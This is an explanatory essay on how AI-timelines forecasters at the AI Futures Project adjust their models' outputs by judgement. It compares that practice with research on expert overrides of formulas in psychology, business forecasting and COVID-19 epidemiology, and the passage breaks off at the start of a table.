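Most people who forecast the full automation of coding or research run a model and then adjust its answer by hand, but readers usually see only the final number. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, lets readers see what its forecasters changed. It publishes its model's output alongside an all-things-considered forecast, the one a forecaster endorses after weighing the model against everything else they believe.

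The AI Futures Project concentrates on two milestones. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It will be hard to judge when either has been reached. A reader of the group's blog objected that no company will ever face the choice in the first definition, so two people could disagree about whether that milestone had been reached. The group replied that the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse.

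### From the model's output to a published forecast

The model tracks effective compute, which is training compute scaled up to reflect better software, and calculates when there will be enough of it for an automated coder. The forecaster supplies a range for each input. The model draws from these ranges many times, and the resulting dates form a probability distribution. An expert adjusts this distribution by identifying something the model leaves out, judging how far and in which direction it should move the date, then shifting the median and widening or narrowing the spread.

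In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each adjust for what their forecasting model omits, and Halstead's section is the easiest to follow. He lists two omissions that should make the automated coder arrive sooner. Preliminary tests suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts in research taste, the ability to pick promising experiments, and he expects AI companies to invest more than the forecasting model's data imply. Two other omissions should delay it: AI systems' poor reasoning or misaligned behaviour may hold back automation, and unknown factors may do the same. He suspects that the uplift trend already reflects the reasoning and alignment problems, so adjusting for them risks counting them twice, but he thinks they could still slow the trend later.

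Halstead finds the model too confident, so he cuts its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He gives no number for any single item.

The model puts about 70% of the probability before 2030, 20% between 2030 and 2035, and 10% later. His adjustment changes the split to 60%, 20% and 20%, doubling the probability of a date after 2035. A simple rule, which a forecaster could write down before running the model, would have given almost the same result. If he had given the model seven-eighths of the weight and the possibility that nobody automates coding before 2035 one-eighth, he would have got 61% before 2030 and 79% before 2035, compared with 60% and 80% in his adjusted forecast.

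Halstead did write rules for the gap between the automated coder and TED-AI. The model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and production, which would make very long gaps unlikely. So he drew a maximum gap for each simulation, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years and no limit. A simulation with an automated coder in 2028 and TED-AI in 2036 keeps its TED-AI date half the time and otherwise moves it to 2033 or 2030. To allow for delays the model omits, he also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a minimum gap of six months. Other people could apply these rules and get the same forecast, although the numbers are his judgement.

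Daniel Kokotajlo slightly narrowed the model's forecast for the automated coder because three ways of setting the requirement for this milestone gave him nearly the same date. The August version of the model can set the requirement from time horizons, from AI companies' revenue, or from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. He also moved the forecast one month earlier because events have run at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

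The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks because they all rely on the same forecast of effective compute, and Kokotajlo chose the inputs for each. An error in that forecast would shift all three dates in the same direction.

### Later for coding, earlier for everything else

In January 2026 Eli Lifland adjusted the model's forecasts, setting his own median about 1.5 years later for the automated coder and about 1.5 years earlier for TED-AI (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*).

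He moved TED-AI earlier because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy, both of which should speed progress once AI can do the coding. He moved the automated coder later because the model may contain undiscovered mistakes and because it assumes that progress on training data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. He guesses that modelling data properly would lengthen the forecast a little. He gave both reasons again in August. Together, his January adjustments cut the time between the median dates for the two milestones from about six years to about three.

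| Forecast made | Forecaster and milestone | Model | Adjusted median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland, superhuman coder | 2027 and 2028 (two versions) | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Lifland, automated coder | about mid-2030 | early 2032 |
| January 2026 | Lifland, TED-AI | about mid-2036 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Lifland, automated coder | November 2029 | mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo, automated coder | June 2028 | mid-2028 |
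| August 2026 | Kokotajlo, automated coder | October 2027 (uplift method only) | one month before the combined model |

The superhuman coder in the first row is a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder. The model dates for January 2026 follow from the 1.5-year gaps. Those for April come from setting every input to its median, which can give a different date from the median of all the simulations. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog copied the August model date from Kokotajlo's forecast page. The same reader gave Kokotajlo's adjusted median for TED-AI as November 2028, compared with December 2030 in January. The AI Futures Project had published no newer timelines update by late November 2026.

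Newspapers have mixed these numbers up. According to Lifland and colleagues, several articles compared the most likely year in the old forecast, 2027, with the new model's date at median inputs, and presented Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but that median was 2028 by the time they published it. A single forecast's most likely year, median and date at median inputs can be years apart.

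Lifland and colleagues have also changed what they forecast. Until August, they had not settled whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. They now forecast what happens if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so the dates in different rows of the table may be answers to slightly different questions.

### Judgement inside the inputs

Kokotajlo exercised his judgement before the model ran. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he cut the time horizon he required for an automated coder, at 80% success, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. His forecast and the model's agree to within weeks in the April rows, which understates how much he adjusted.

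The cut removes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months at the four-month doubling time he estimated at that point. His median moved by about a year and a half in total, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The rest of the shift came mainly from new measurements and from lowering his assumed doubling time from 5.5 months.

Opus 4.6 affected this forecast in two ways. Its measured time horizon was part of the data used to set the trend, and Kokotajlo lowered the requirement for how good AI has to be because of his impression of the model. This isn't necessarily double counting, because how fast AI improves and how good it has to be are separate questions. A reader who looked only for changes to the output would have missed the second effect.

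Differences in inputs also explain most of the disagreement between the two forecasters. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland replaced Kokotajlo's inputs with his own, one at a time. Changing the doubling time from 4 to 4.5 months moved the forecast arrival of the automated coder from June to October 2028. Then changing the required horizon from one year to 125 years moved it to December 2029, almost exactly Lifland's own date. The second change added 14 months rather than the 31 it would have added at a constant 4.5 months per doubling, because doublings get faster over time in the model. Part of the disagreement about the required horizon is over how to count the length of a task that many people work on in parallel, which METR's data can't resolve. Lifland attributes the disagreement that inputs don't explain to a "pure vibes-level difference".

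Coding uplift gives a simpler example. Let $u_0$ be today's uplift, $u^*$ the uplift that an automated coder would provide, and $D$ the doubling time of uplift minus one. Then the wait is

$$t = D \log_2 \frac{u^*-1}{u_0-1}.$$

Kokotajlo's medians in August were $u_0 = 2$, $u^* = 20$ and $D = 5$ months. They give 21 months, or about May 2028. (The full model gives an earlier date because the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more of the work.)

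The five-month figure is itself the result of two adjustments. Surveys of Anthropic's employees put uplift at 1.25 for one AI model and at 4 for another about seven months later, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. The newer model was also ahead of the long-term trend, and correcting for this gives 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised the figure to five, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who felt that progress was slower. In the formula, two months gives a date around the end of April 2027, 3.5 months gives November 2027 and five gives May 2028, so Kokotajlo's adjustments moved the forecast by more than a year before anyone ran the model.

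Today's uplift is just as uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, and the figure from the Anthropic survey is 4. With his other two inputs unchanged, the wait falls from 44 months at an uplift of 1.04 to 13 months at 4.

### The dispute over the *AI 2027* model

In June 2025, a pseudonymous computational physicist published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. Much of it was about how the forecasters chose the model's curve and inputs.

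They gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T$, then $n$ doublings take

$$T\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}) = 10\,T\,(1-0.9^n),$$

which never exceeds $10T$. With $T$ at 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite within 45 months, whatever its starting value. Somebody tried the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026. The critic also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They fitted about equally well, yet by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

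The critic then applied the model's formula for how much AI speeds up AI research to past years. The formula implied that progress in 2025 was already 66% faster than in 2022. Nikola Jurkovic, who built the model with Lifland, had estimated the gain from AI assistance at 3% to 30%.

Another objection concerned RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research tasks. The forecasters fitted a curve to its scores to estimate when AI would match the best human, with an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027. The simulation instead used ranges that the forecasters had set by hand, September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. A table in their write-up listed these ranges, as the critic acknowledged after first missing it, but readers could easily think that the fitted curve determined the result.

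Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that a graph they had circulated did not represent the model, withdrew one of their arguments for the accelerating curve and awarded the critic a $500 bounty. He defended the ranges set by hand, because he thinks forecasters should adjust their inputs by intuition when they know something that isn't in the data. He added that a curve fitted freely to the RE-Bench scores would level off at about 0.5, although reference solutions already score 1. He argued that nobody can forecast such a milestone from data alone, and that a rough model that includes every important factor is better than a tidy one that omits them.

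Lifland is right about the ceiling, since a forecast maximum should not be below a score that people have already achieved. The critic is right that readers should be able to tell a fitted number from a chosen one. The group now partly agrees with the critic about the accelerating curve. Lifland and colleagues list several "huge weaknesses" of the time-horizon method, including strong disagreement over how far the trend will accelerate, which can lead to vastly different predictions. That is one of their reasons for adding uplift and revenue. In July 2025, Lifland also moved his median for TED-AI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

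### Two answers from the same forecasters

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* also combined calculation with judgement. Cotra used trends in chip prices, spending and algorithms to calculate when developers could afford each of six possible requirements for training compute. These ranged from the computing a person's brain does while growing up to all the computing evolution needed to produce the human brain. She then used her judgement to assign a probability of 5% to the brain-based requirement, 10% to the evolution-based one, 75% to the other four combined and 10% to none of the six being right.

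Cotra could not have derived those weights from data, but people could check the trends in her forecast, and one of them now looks much too slow. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. By 2023, Epoch AI's default range for a similar input implied a halving every 6 to 17 months. Faster algorithmic progress brings all six dates forward, so she could not have avoided that error by choosing different weights.

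Epoch's range comes from its Direct Approach, an interactive model from May 2023 that works much like Cotra's but estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws instead of biology. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute used it in a comparison with forecasts from the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts spent four months on questions about catastrophic risk. Some of these questions matched the model's inputs, so Hadshar replaced Epoch's figures for spending and algorithmic progress with the tournament's answers and left the other inputs unchanged. Participants had also directly estimated the chance of transformative AI by 2070 in a follow-up survey.

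| | Epoch's inputs | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival year in the model | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2070 in the model | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Chance by 2070, asked directly | | 3.75% | 16% |

For the superforecasters, the model's probability is 14 times their own. For the experts it is four times.

Someone who trusts the model can argue that the forecasters haven't drawn the conclusion that their own beliefs imply. They accepted numbers for spending and algorithms that make enough compute by 2070 more likely than not, but gave the result a tiny probability. Perhaps they found the conclusion too strange to state, or never worked it out.

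The forecasters can reply that they endorsed a few of the model's inputs but never the model itself. The direct question defined the arrival of transformative AI as a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous record. Even if someone can afford the training run, regulation, missing data or slow adoption could prevent that growth, and the model covers none of them. Epoch itself warned that the model's outputs were not its authors' all-things-considered views.

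If such growth requires the compute, and the model is right about when the compute arrives, a superforecaster's two answers imply about a 7% chance ($0.0375/0.53$) that the growth follows by 2070, given enough compute. The experts' answers imply about 25%. Tournament organisers could ask forecasters for this probability directly. If superforecasters answered 7%, their low growth forecast would be a considered judgement about economics, but if they answered 50%, that forecast would contradict their other beliefs.

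The direct answers also have problems. In the main part of the tournament, the superforecasters who later completed the survey gave a median probability of 2.75% for growth above 15% by 2100. In the survey, their median for the same growth by 2070 was 3.75%. An event can't be more likely by 2070 than by 2100, so these medians are consistent only if the forecasters changed their minds. At probabilities this low, small differences in mood or wording may affect the answers as much as evidence does.

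The model's figures also involved some discretion. Each is an average of five runs because the output varies between runs. Three of about 50 runs gave a median after 2100, and Hadshar excluded them as a probable glitch after asking Epoch's staff. The exclusion seems reasonable, and readers can judge it because Hadshar reported it.

Many of the inputs can be scored decades before the final probabilities. The superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. They also expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91%. Even at 11% growth, the superforecasters' largest run would cost about $90 million in 2033, compared with $1.1 billion at the bottom of Epoch's range. Spending growth was the biggest cause of the difference between the model's results with the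 two sets of inputs, so a few years of spending data would help considerably in judging which set to trust.

### Does adjustment add knowledge or confirm a belief?

Experts often know things that a model omits. Lifland and Halstead are surely right that AI could speed up chip design, and a forecast that ignores this omits something important. But experts can adjust only for the omissions they think of. In January, the omissions Lifland listed all pointed to a faster transition from the automated coder to TED-AI. By August, the group had noticed that the model also omitted the time needed to retrain AI systems with new algorithms, and adding it made the transition somewhat slower. Nobody had explicitly adjusted for retraining time because nobody had thought of it, and Halstead suspects there are more such gaps.

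Lifland used a different kind of knowledge when he delayed the coding milestone. He distrusted the model because it was new and barely tested, so in April 2025 he forecast a superhuman coder in 2030, when the model's median was as early as 2027 or 2028, depending on the version. Eight months later, *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) presented a replacement that forecast full coding automation three to five years later than the old model, a shift in the direction he had guessed. He now thinks 2030 looks more right than the old model's date, but no such coder has arrived, and comparing one forecast with a newer one doesn't show that either is accurate. A procedure could also account for general distrust of untested models without an expert each time, by applying a preset discount that shrinks as the model passes tests.

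Good evidence supports the worry that forecasters adjust towards answers they already believe, and most of it comes from the forecasters themselves. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028 and credited the group's modelling, but added that it probably convinced him because events had already shaped his intuitions. Lifland moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, which he attributes at least partly to spending time around people who forecast earlier dates. He has forgotten the other reasons. When another commenter found his defence of the *AI 2027* model unsatisfying, he conceded that he had probably tuned its inputs towards his beliefs to some extent, though he had tried not to.

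The group now tries to choose inputs without looking at the results. Lifland and colleagues admit that in one case Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs. Choosing inputs before seeing results is worth copying, but it offers limited protection to people who have worked with a model for months, because they know without running it that a shorter doubling time means an earlier date.

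But the models have also changed the forecasters' minds. Lifland moved his median from 2035 to 2032 in December 2024, partly because early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he expected. He moved it back to 2035 in November 2025 after intermediate results from the next model. These changes suggest that he was not using the models only to confirm his beliefs.

A forecaster's considered view can change even when the model and the evidence stay the same. In the discussion of the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, one commenter first placed their forecast between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After thinking more carefully, they decided they were close to Lifland on both milestones, and observed that their views weren't very stable on reflection. If a forecaster's view changes by six months from one week to the next, a single six-month adjustment contains little information.

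Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about timelines even though they use the same model, see the same data and discuss both regularly. In January 2026 their medians for TED-AI were about four years apart, and in April both moved about 1.5 years earlier, so the gap remained. In August a reader raised this in the forum discussion of the update by Lifland and colleagues, and asked which milestones would resolve the disagreement. Lifland called the situation "somewhat concerning", but nobody who replied named any milestones. In April the group had mentioned one piece of evidence that would change its forecasts, a clear upward bend in the METR trend, but that would make both men's dates earlier.

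## What other fields found when experts adjusted fixed forecasts

Nobody can yet score most of the AI forecasts that experts have adjusted, because the dates they cover haven't arrived. Psychologists, sales planners and epidemiologists have been able to check forecasts against outcomes for much longer.

### Clinical judgement against formulas

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe it as the earliest comparison they know of between expert judgement and a formula. Burgess took 21 facts about each offender, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also predicted who would succeed on parole.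 They were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and a formula had predicted the same outcome. A formula here means any procedure that gives the same answer to everyone who applies it to the same facts, such as a regression equation or a simple count. Meehl scored one study in the experts' favour, but it contained a statistical error. With that error corrected, the formulas were at least as accurate as the experts in every study.

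A formula can also use expert opinion as its input. In 1941 Wittman used a 30-item scale to predict how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Psychiatrists rated the patients on many of the items, including some as speculative as whether a patient's character was more anal than oral. Wittman chose the weights by judgement, drawing on earlier research. Grove and Meehl's figures imply that the scale was right for about 81% of 343 patients, while the psychiatrists' own predictions were right for about 45%. The psychiatrists' ratings were useful, but the scale combined them much better than the psychiatrists did.

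Grove later led a meta-analysis of 136 studies, which contained 617 comparisons. The studies covered medical diagnosis, parole violations, business failures and football results. His team counted the formula or the experts as more accurate only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct predictions. By this standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. In most studies the experts had all the formula's information and more, and the formula never had extra information.

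The eight cases in which experts beat the formulas had nothing obvious in common. According to the full report, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), the formulas' advantage did not depend on the task or on the experts' experience. Experts did relatively worse when their information included a clinical interview, which is evidence against the idea that meeting the patient gives experts an edge.

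Grove and Meehl are inclined to count the 64 ties in the formula's favour because formulas are cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. But a team that publishes a few AI forecasts a year saves little by dispensing with its experts, so for that team the ties don't favour the formula.

These studies also mostly compare an expert's own prediction with a formula's, so they are more relevant to surveys that ask researchers for a date than to Lifland's or Halstead's adjustments, which start from a model's output.

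### Why simple formulas do well

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) shows that formulas often don't need weights fitted to past cases, though better weights from such fitting would be a natural explanation for formulas' advantage over experts. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan compared experts with several kinds of formula on five data sets.

The simplest formula gives every variable equal weight. It puts the variables on a common scale, reverses the sign of any that fall as the outcome rises, and adds them up. Another formula uses random weights with the correct signs. A statistician can also build a model of the expert by fitting an equation to the expert's own predictions, then use it in the expert's place. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes.

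| What people predicted | Experts | Model of the expert | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Staff ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
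| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

The judges in the two rows on grades were graduate students, so calling them "experts" overstates their qualifications. The 0.19 for staff ratings comes from only 23 of the 111 students because the admissions committee changed its rating scale from year to year.

The model of the expert does better than the expert in every row, even though it knows nothing that the expert doesn't. Its advantage is consistency. Suppose an expert's predictions consist of a steady policy plus random variation from case to case. If the policy has a correlation of $r$ with the outcome, and a share $R$ of the variance in the predictions comes from the policy, then the predictions have a correlation of

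$$r\sqrt{R}.$$

For the Illinois judges, $r$ is about 0.50 and the actual correlation is 0.33, so $R$ is about 0.44. If inconsistency were the only difference, more than half of the variance in their predictions would be noise.

The experts' weights added little, since random weights did about as well or better. The choice of weights has a limited effect because formulas with quite different weights often give similar answers. For example, if $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated and on the same scale, $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of 0.80.

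When data are scarce, fitted weights can predict worse than equal ones. Dawes suggests that a regression may need 15 or 20 cases per variable before its weights beat equal ones on new cases. Regression did better on the psychiatric data, which had 861 patients and 11 variables, while equal weights did better on the Illinois data, which had 90 students and 10 variables. The threshold is rough, since equal weights also did better at Oregon, with 111 students and three variables. The frontier data of Pimpale and colleagues contain only seven AI systems, so someone who wants to predict benchmark scores from compute, spending and release date together would do better to weight the three equally than to fit the weights.

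Experts also react to information that doesn't help. In a study that Dawes describes, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right about 74% of the time on average. Predictions based on the ratio of assets to liabilities alone were right 80% of the time, and only nine officers did better.

But someone has to know to compare assets and liabilities. Dawes thinks people are good at choosing which variables to look at but bad at combining them. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the specific features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

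Dawes compared experts and formulas on the five data sets using correlations, which measure whether a forecaster ranks cases correctly. Someone who dates every AI milestone exactly five years late would have a perfect correlation. Dawes defends the measure because a university choosing among applicants only needs to rank them. A team that publishes a date also needs the date itself to be right, and a formula with equal weights can't produce one without further data to set the scale.

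### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for overruling a formula. A sociologist has an equation that predicts who will go to the cinema, and it gives a probability of 0.84 that Professor X will go on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that Professor X broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The equation has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare to have been worth including, but keeping the forecast at 0.84 would be absurd.

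Everyone in this debate agrees about the cast. The dispute is over how many real cases resemble it, and Grove and Meehl answer with some arithmetic. Suppose that experts overrule a formula on a yes-or-no question in a share $d$ of cases, and that a share $h$ of those overrides are right. Where the experts agree with the formula, both have the same accuracy. Where they disagree, one is right and the other wrong, so the experts' advantage is

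$$dh - d(1-h) = d(2h-1).$$

Overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. If experts disagree with a formula in 30% of cases, and are right in 50% of all cases while the formula is right in 60%, then $h$, the share of overrides that are right, is only one-third. Since the studies rarely find experts more accurate than formulas, Grove and Meehl conclude that overrides tend to be wrong.

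That conclusion is a little hasty, as they go on to acknowledge. Many disagreements involve no special fact, because experts also weigh ordinary facts inconsistently. Suppose experts disagree with a formula in 25 of 100 cases. In five, they have found a real broken leg, and they are right in four of those. In the other 20, they have only weighed the usual facts differently, and they are right in seven. The experts are then right in 11 of the 25 cases and the formula is right in 14. A forecaster who used the formula and overrode it only in the five broken-leg cases would be right in 17.

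Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated these two kinds of disagreement. They advised overriding only for clear-cut exceptions and setting a high threshold. This is sensible, but in 1996 the advice was based on reasoning rather than a test.

Experts will probably see too many broken legs. Any one exceptional fact is rare, but there are so many kinds that an expert who looks hard enough will find something unusual about almost every case. Experts also remember when they could have corrected the formula's error and forget when they would have spoiled a correct forecast. Training may not fix this. In one of the studies, judges learned the right answer immediately after each of 861 predictions and still did much worse than a simple formula with four variables.

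The cast is a stronger reason for an override than most because it is nearly certain both that the leg is in a cast and that a person in a hip cast stays at home. In AI forecasting, the closest equivalent is a published result. If a trend line reaches 90% on a benchmark next year, and a developer has just posted a verified score of 92%, the forecaster should drop the trend line. The researcher who moves her date from 2028 to 2031 because training data will run short has a much weaker case, since she can't measure the shortage precisely and nobody knows how much a shortage of a given size would slow progress.

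### Adjustments in business and economics

Planners in supply-chain companies usually start from a computer's demand forecast and decide whether to change it. They are supposed to change it for exceptional circumstances, such as a promotion missing from the computer's sales history. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four such companies to see whether the changes made the forecasts more accurate.

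In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction.

The likely reason is that planners make large changes when they know something specific, and small ones when a number looks slightly off. A planner who cuts a forecast also has to disappoint the sales team, so she probably has good evidence for the cut, whereas optimism is enough for an increase. This doesn't mean planners should make larger adjustments, because a planner who has no news will only make a larger mistake by moving the forecast 40% instead of 4%.

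In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, a report for practitioners, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) call these companies' use of adjustments excessive. They ask whether forecasts would be any less accurate if planners made half as many adjustments.

An adjustment can point the right way and still be too big. Let $e$ be the outcome minus the model's forecast, and let $a$ be the expert's adjustment, so that the error after adjustment is $e - a$. The average squared error then changes by

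$$E[(e-a)^2] - E[e^2] = E[a^2] - 2E[ae] = E[a^2](1-2\beta), \qquad \beta = \frac{E[ae]}{E[a^2]}.$$

$\beta$ is roughly the fraction of an adjustment that turns out to be justified. If a planner raises forecasts by 100 units and demand then exceeds the model's forecasts by 60 units on average, $\beta$ is 0.6. Adjustments reduce the squared error only if $\beta$ is above one-half. Scaling the adjustments by a fraction $w$ changes the squared error by $E[a^2](w^2 - 2w\beta)$, which is lowest when $w = \beta$, so the planner above should have added 60 units.

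A simple compromise is to average the model's forecast and the expert's, which means setting $w$ to one-half in the formula. The average beats the model whenever $\beta$ is above one-quarter, and beats the expert whenever $\beta$ is below three-quarters. Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch tested this in 1990 on managers' forecasts, including forecasts of catalogue sales and coupon use. In all five business settings they studied, a combination of model and manager did better than either alone, and they recommended equal weights as a rule of thumb.

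Their result is compatible with Meehl's because the two men asked a different question. Meehl's studies show whether experts or models are more accurate, which leaves open whether the less accurate one had useful information. Even if a manager is less accurate than a model, the average of their forecasts can be more accurate than the model alone, provided that the manager's errors differ enough from the model's.

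Macroeconomic forecasters have also adjusted their models' forecasts for decades. In 1990, the economist Stephen McNees examined adjustments by prominent American forecasters and found that they improved accuracy more often than not but tended to be too large. In the terms above, that suggests a $\beta$ between one-half and one. These forecasters could use recent data that their models left out, which AI forecasters often can't do. For example, an economist who has seen two months of retail sales has a good deal of information about the current quarter that isn't in a model using only complete quarters.

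Estimating $\beta$ takes a record of adjustments and outcomes, which doesn't exist yet for long-range AI forecasts. Until it does, averaging the fixed forecast and the expert's is a reasonable default. Applying a fraction $w$ of each adjustment instead of the best fraction, $\beta$, adds $E[a^2](w-\beta)^2$ to the expected squared error. If $\beta$ could be anywhere between 0 and 1, choosing one-half limits the added error to a quarter of $E[a^2]$, and any other choice could add more. For the team whose model gives 2028 and whose researcher expects 2031, the halfway date is the middle of 2029. If the researcher's adjustments usually point the wrong way, $\beta$ is negative and the team should ignore them instead of averaging.

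### Forecasting an epidemic

Sales and economic output mostly change by a few per cent between forecasts. Epidemics are more like AI progress, because they can grow exponentially and governments react to them. During the second wave of COVID-19, research groups sent weekly forecasts for Germany and Poland to a shared hub, which recorded them before the outcomes were known.

The most relevant study here is *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022). For 21 weeks from October 2020, volunteers viewed recent data in a web application and drew a forecast for each of the next four weeks, with a range of uncertainty. The researchers averaged these into a crowd forecast. They also ran a model that estimated how many people each infected person was infecting and assumed that this number would stay constant, roughly extending the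 latest exponential trend. They did not adjust its output or refine the model in response to past performance, but they changed one of its assumptions on 9 November, so the procedure was only nearly fixed.

They compared the crowd's and the trend model's forecasts with an ensemble, the median of all the other groups' forecasts. Each score is a weighted interval score divided by the ensemble's, so a score below 1 is better than the ensemble. For cases two weeks ahead, the crowd scored 0.89 and the trend model 1.40. For deaths, the crowd scored 1.26. The same people, forecasting the same epidemic, therefore did better than both the ensemble and the trend model on cases but worse than the ensemble on deaths.

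The timing of information probably explains much of the difference. People who will die in the next two weeks have mostly caught the disease already, and many of them appear in the case figures. A model can apply a typical delay and fatality rate to those figures, a calculation people do badly by eye. New cases depend much more on what people and governments do next. A volunteer who reads that schools will close on Monday can lower her forecast, but a model that holds the infection rate constant can't account for the closure.

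Such an omission causes large errors when cases are growing exponentially. Suppose a country has 10,000 cases a week and the number is doubling weekly. The trend model forecasts 40,000 weekly cases in two weeks' time. If new restrictions stop the growth at once, weekly cases will stay at 10,000, and the forecast will be four times too high. A few such misses can dominate an average score. The trend model's scores were the most erratic, and Bosse and colleagues attribute much of the crowd's success to avoiding very large errors.

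The study is limited evidence. Only 32 people took part, most of them once, and a typical forecast combined the views of six. The only two who forecast every week also helped write the study. The crowd's ranges were too narrow, even where it scored best. And the ensemble it was compared with wasn't purely mechanical, since epidemiologists often adjust their own models' output.

Another study of the same hub, *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, compared forecasts from 13 teams over ten weeks. It focused on forecasts one and two weeks ahead because changing restrictions affect those less. The ensemble did well, especially on coverage, but did not clearly beat every individual model. AI forecasters can also choose a horizon short enough that policy has little time to change the outcome, though two weeks in an epidemic may correspond to a few months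 in AI.

A follow-up in Britain tested a method closer to what AI forecasters do. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (2024), Bosse, Abbott and colleagues let people forecast cases and deaths for 13 weeks in the summer of 2021. Participants could forecast the numbers directly, or start from a model's estimate of how many people each infected person would infect and change it if they wished. A simulation then converted that estimate into forecasts. Kokotajlo makes a similar adjustment when he changes the doubling time in his timelines model.

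Adjusting the input worked about as well as forecasting directly for cases, but worse for deaths. The application let participants preview the cases that their input implied, but not the deaths, and they couldn't change the assumed fatality rate or the delay between a case and a death. An expert who adjusts one input has to accept how the rest of the model uses it. Seeing the implied deaths would have let participants notice an implausible forecast, but also tune the input until they got the answer they expected.

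In this study, people and the ensemble did about equally well overall, but the comparison depended on the scoring method. Scoring the raw case counts gives most weight to weeks with many cases. The researchers also scored the logarithms of the forecasts, which penalizes a forecast of double the true number equally whether that number is 1,000 or 100,000. People forecasting AI capabilities face the same choice with time horizons, because a ten-hour error matters far more for a system with a short horizon than for one with a long horizon.

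Forecasters' experience with a disease may also affect how well they do against models. Bosse and colleagues describe earlier work in which people beat computer models at forecasting two American flu seasons but did worse on an outbreak of chikungunya, a virus that was new to the region. Models have little data on a new disease, but people have little experience of it either. This is a reason to doubt the argument that forecasters should rely on experts because AI is too new for models.

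### What carries over to AI

Fixed rules do well when there are many similar cases to learn from, when the relations between variables stay the same, and when outcomes arrive quickly enough to expose a bad rule. Adjustments help when an expert has information missing from the data or knows about a coming event. AI benchmarks only partly meet these conditions.

| Condition | Favours | Does it hold for AI benchmarks? |
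|---|---|---|
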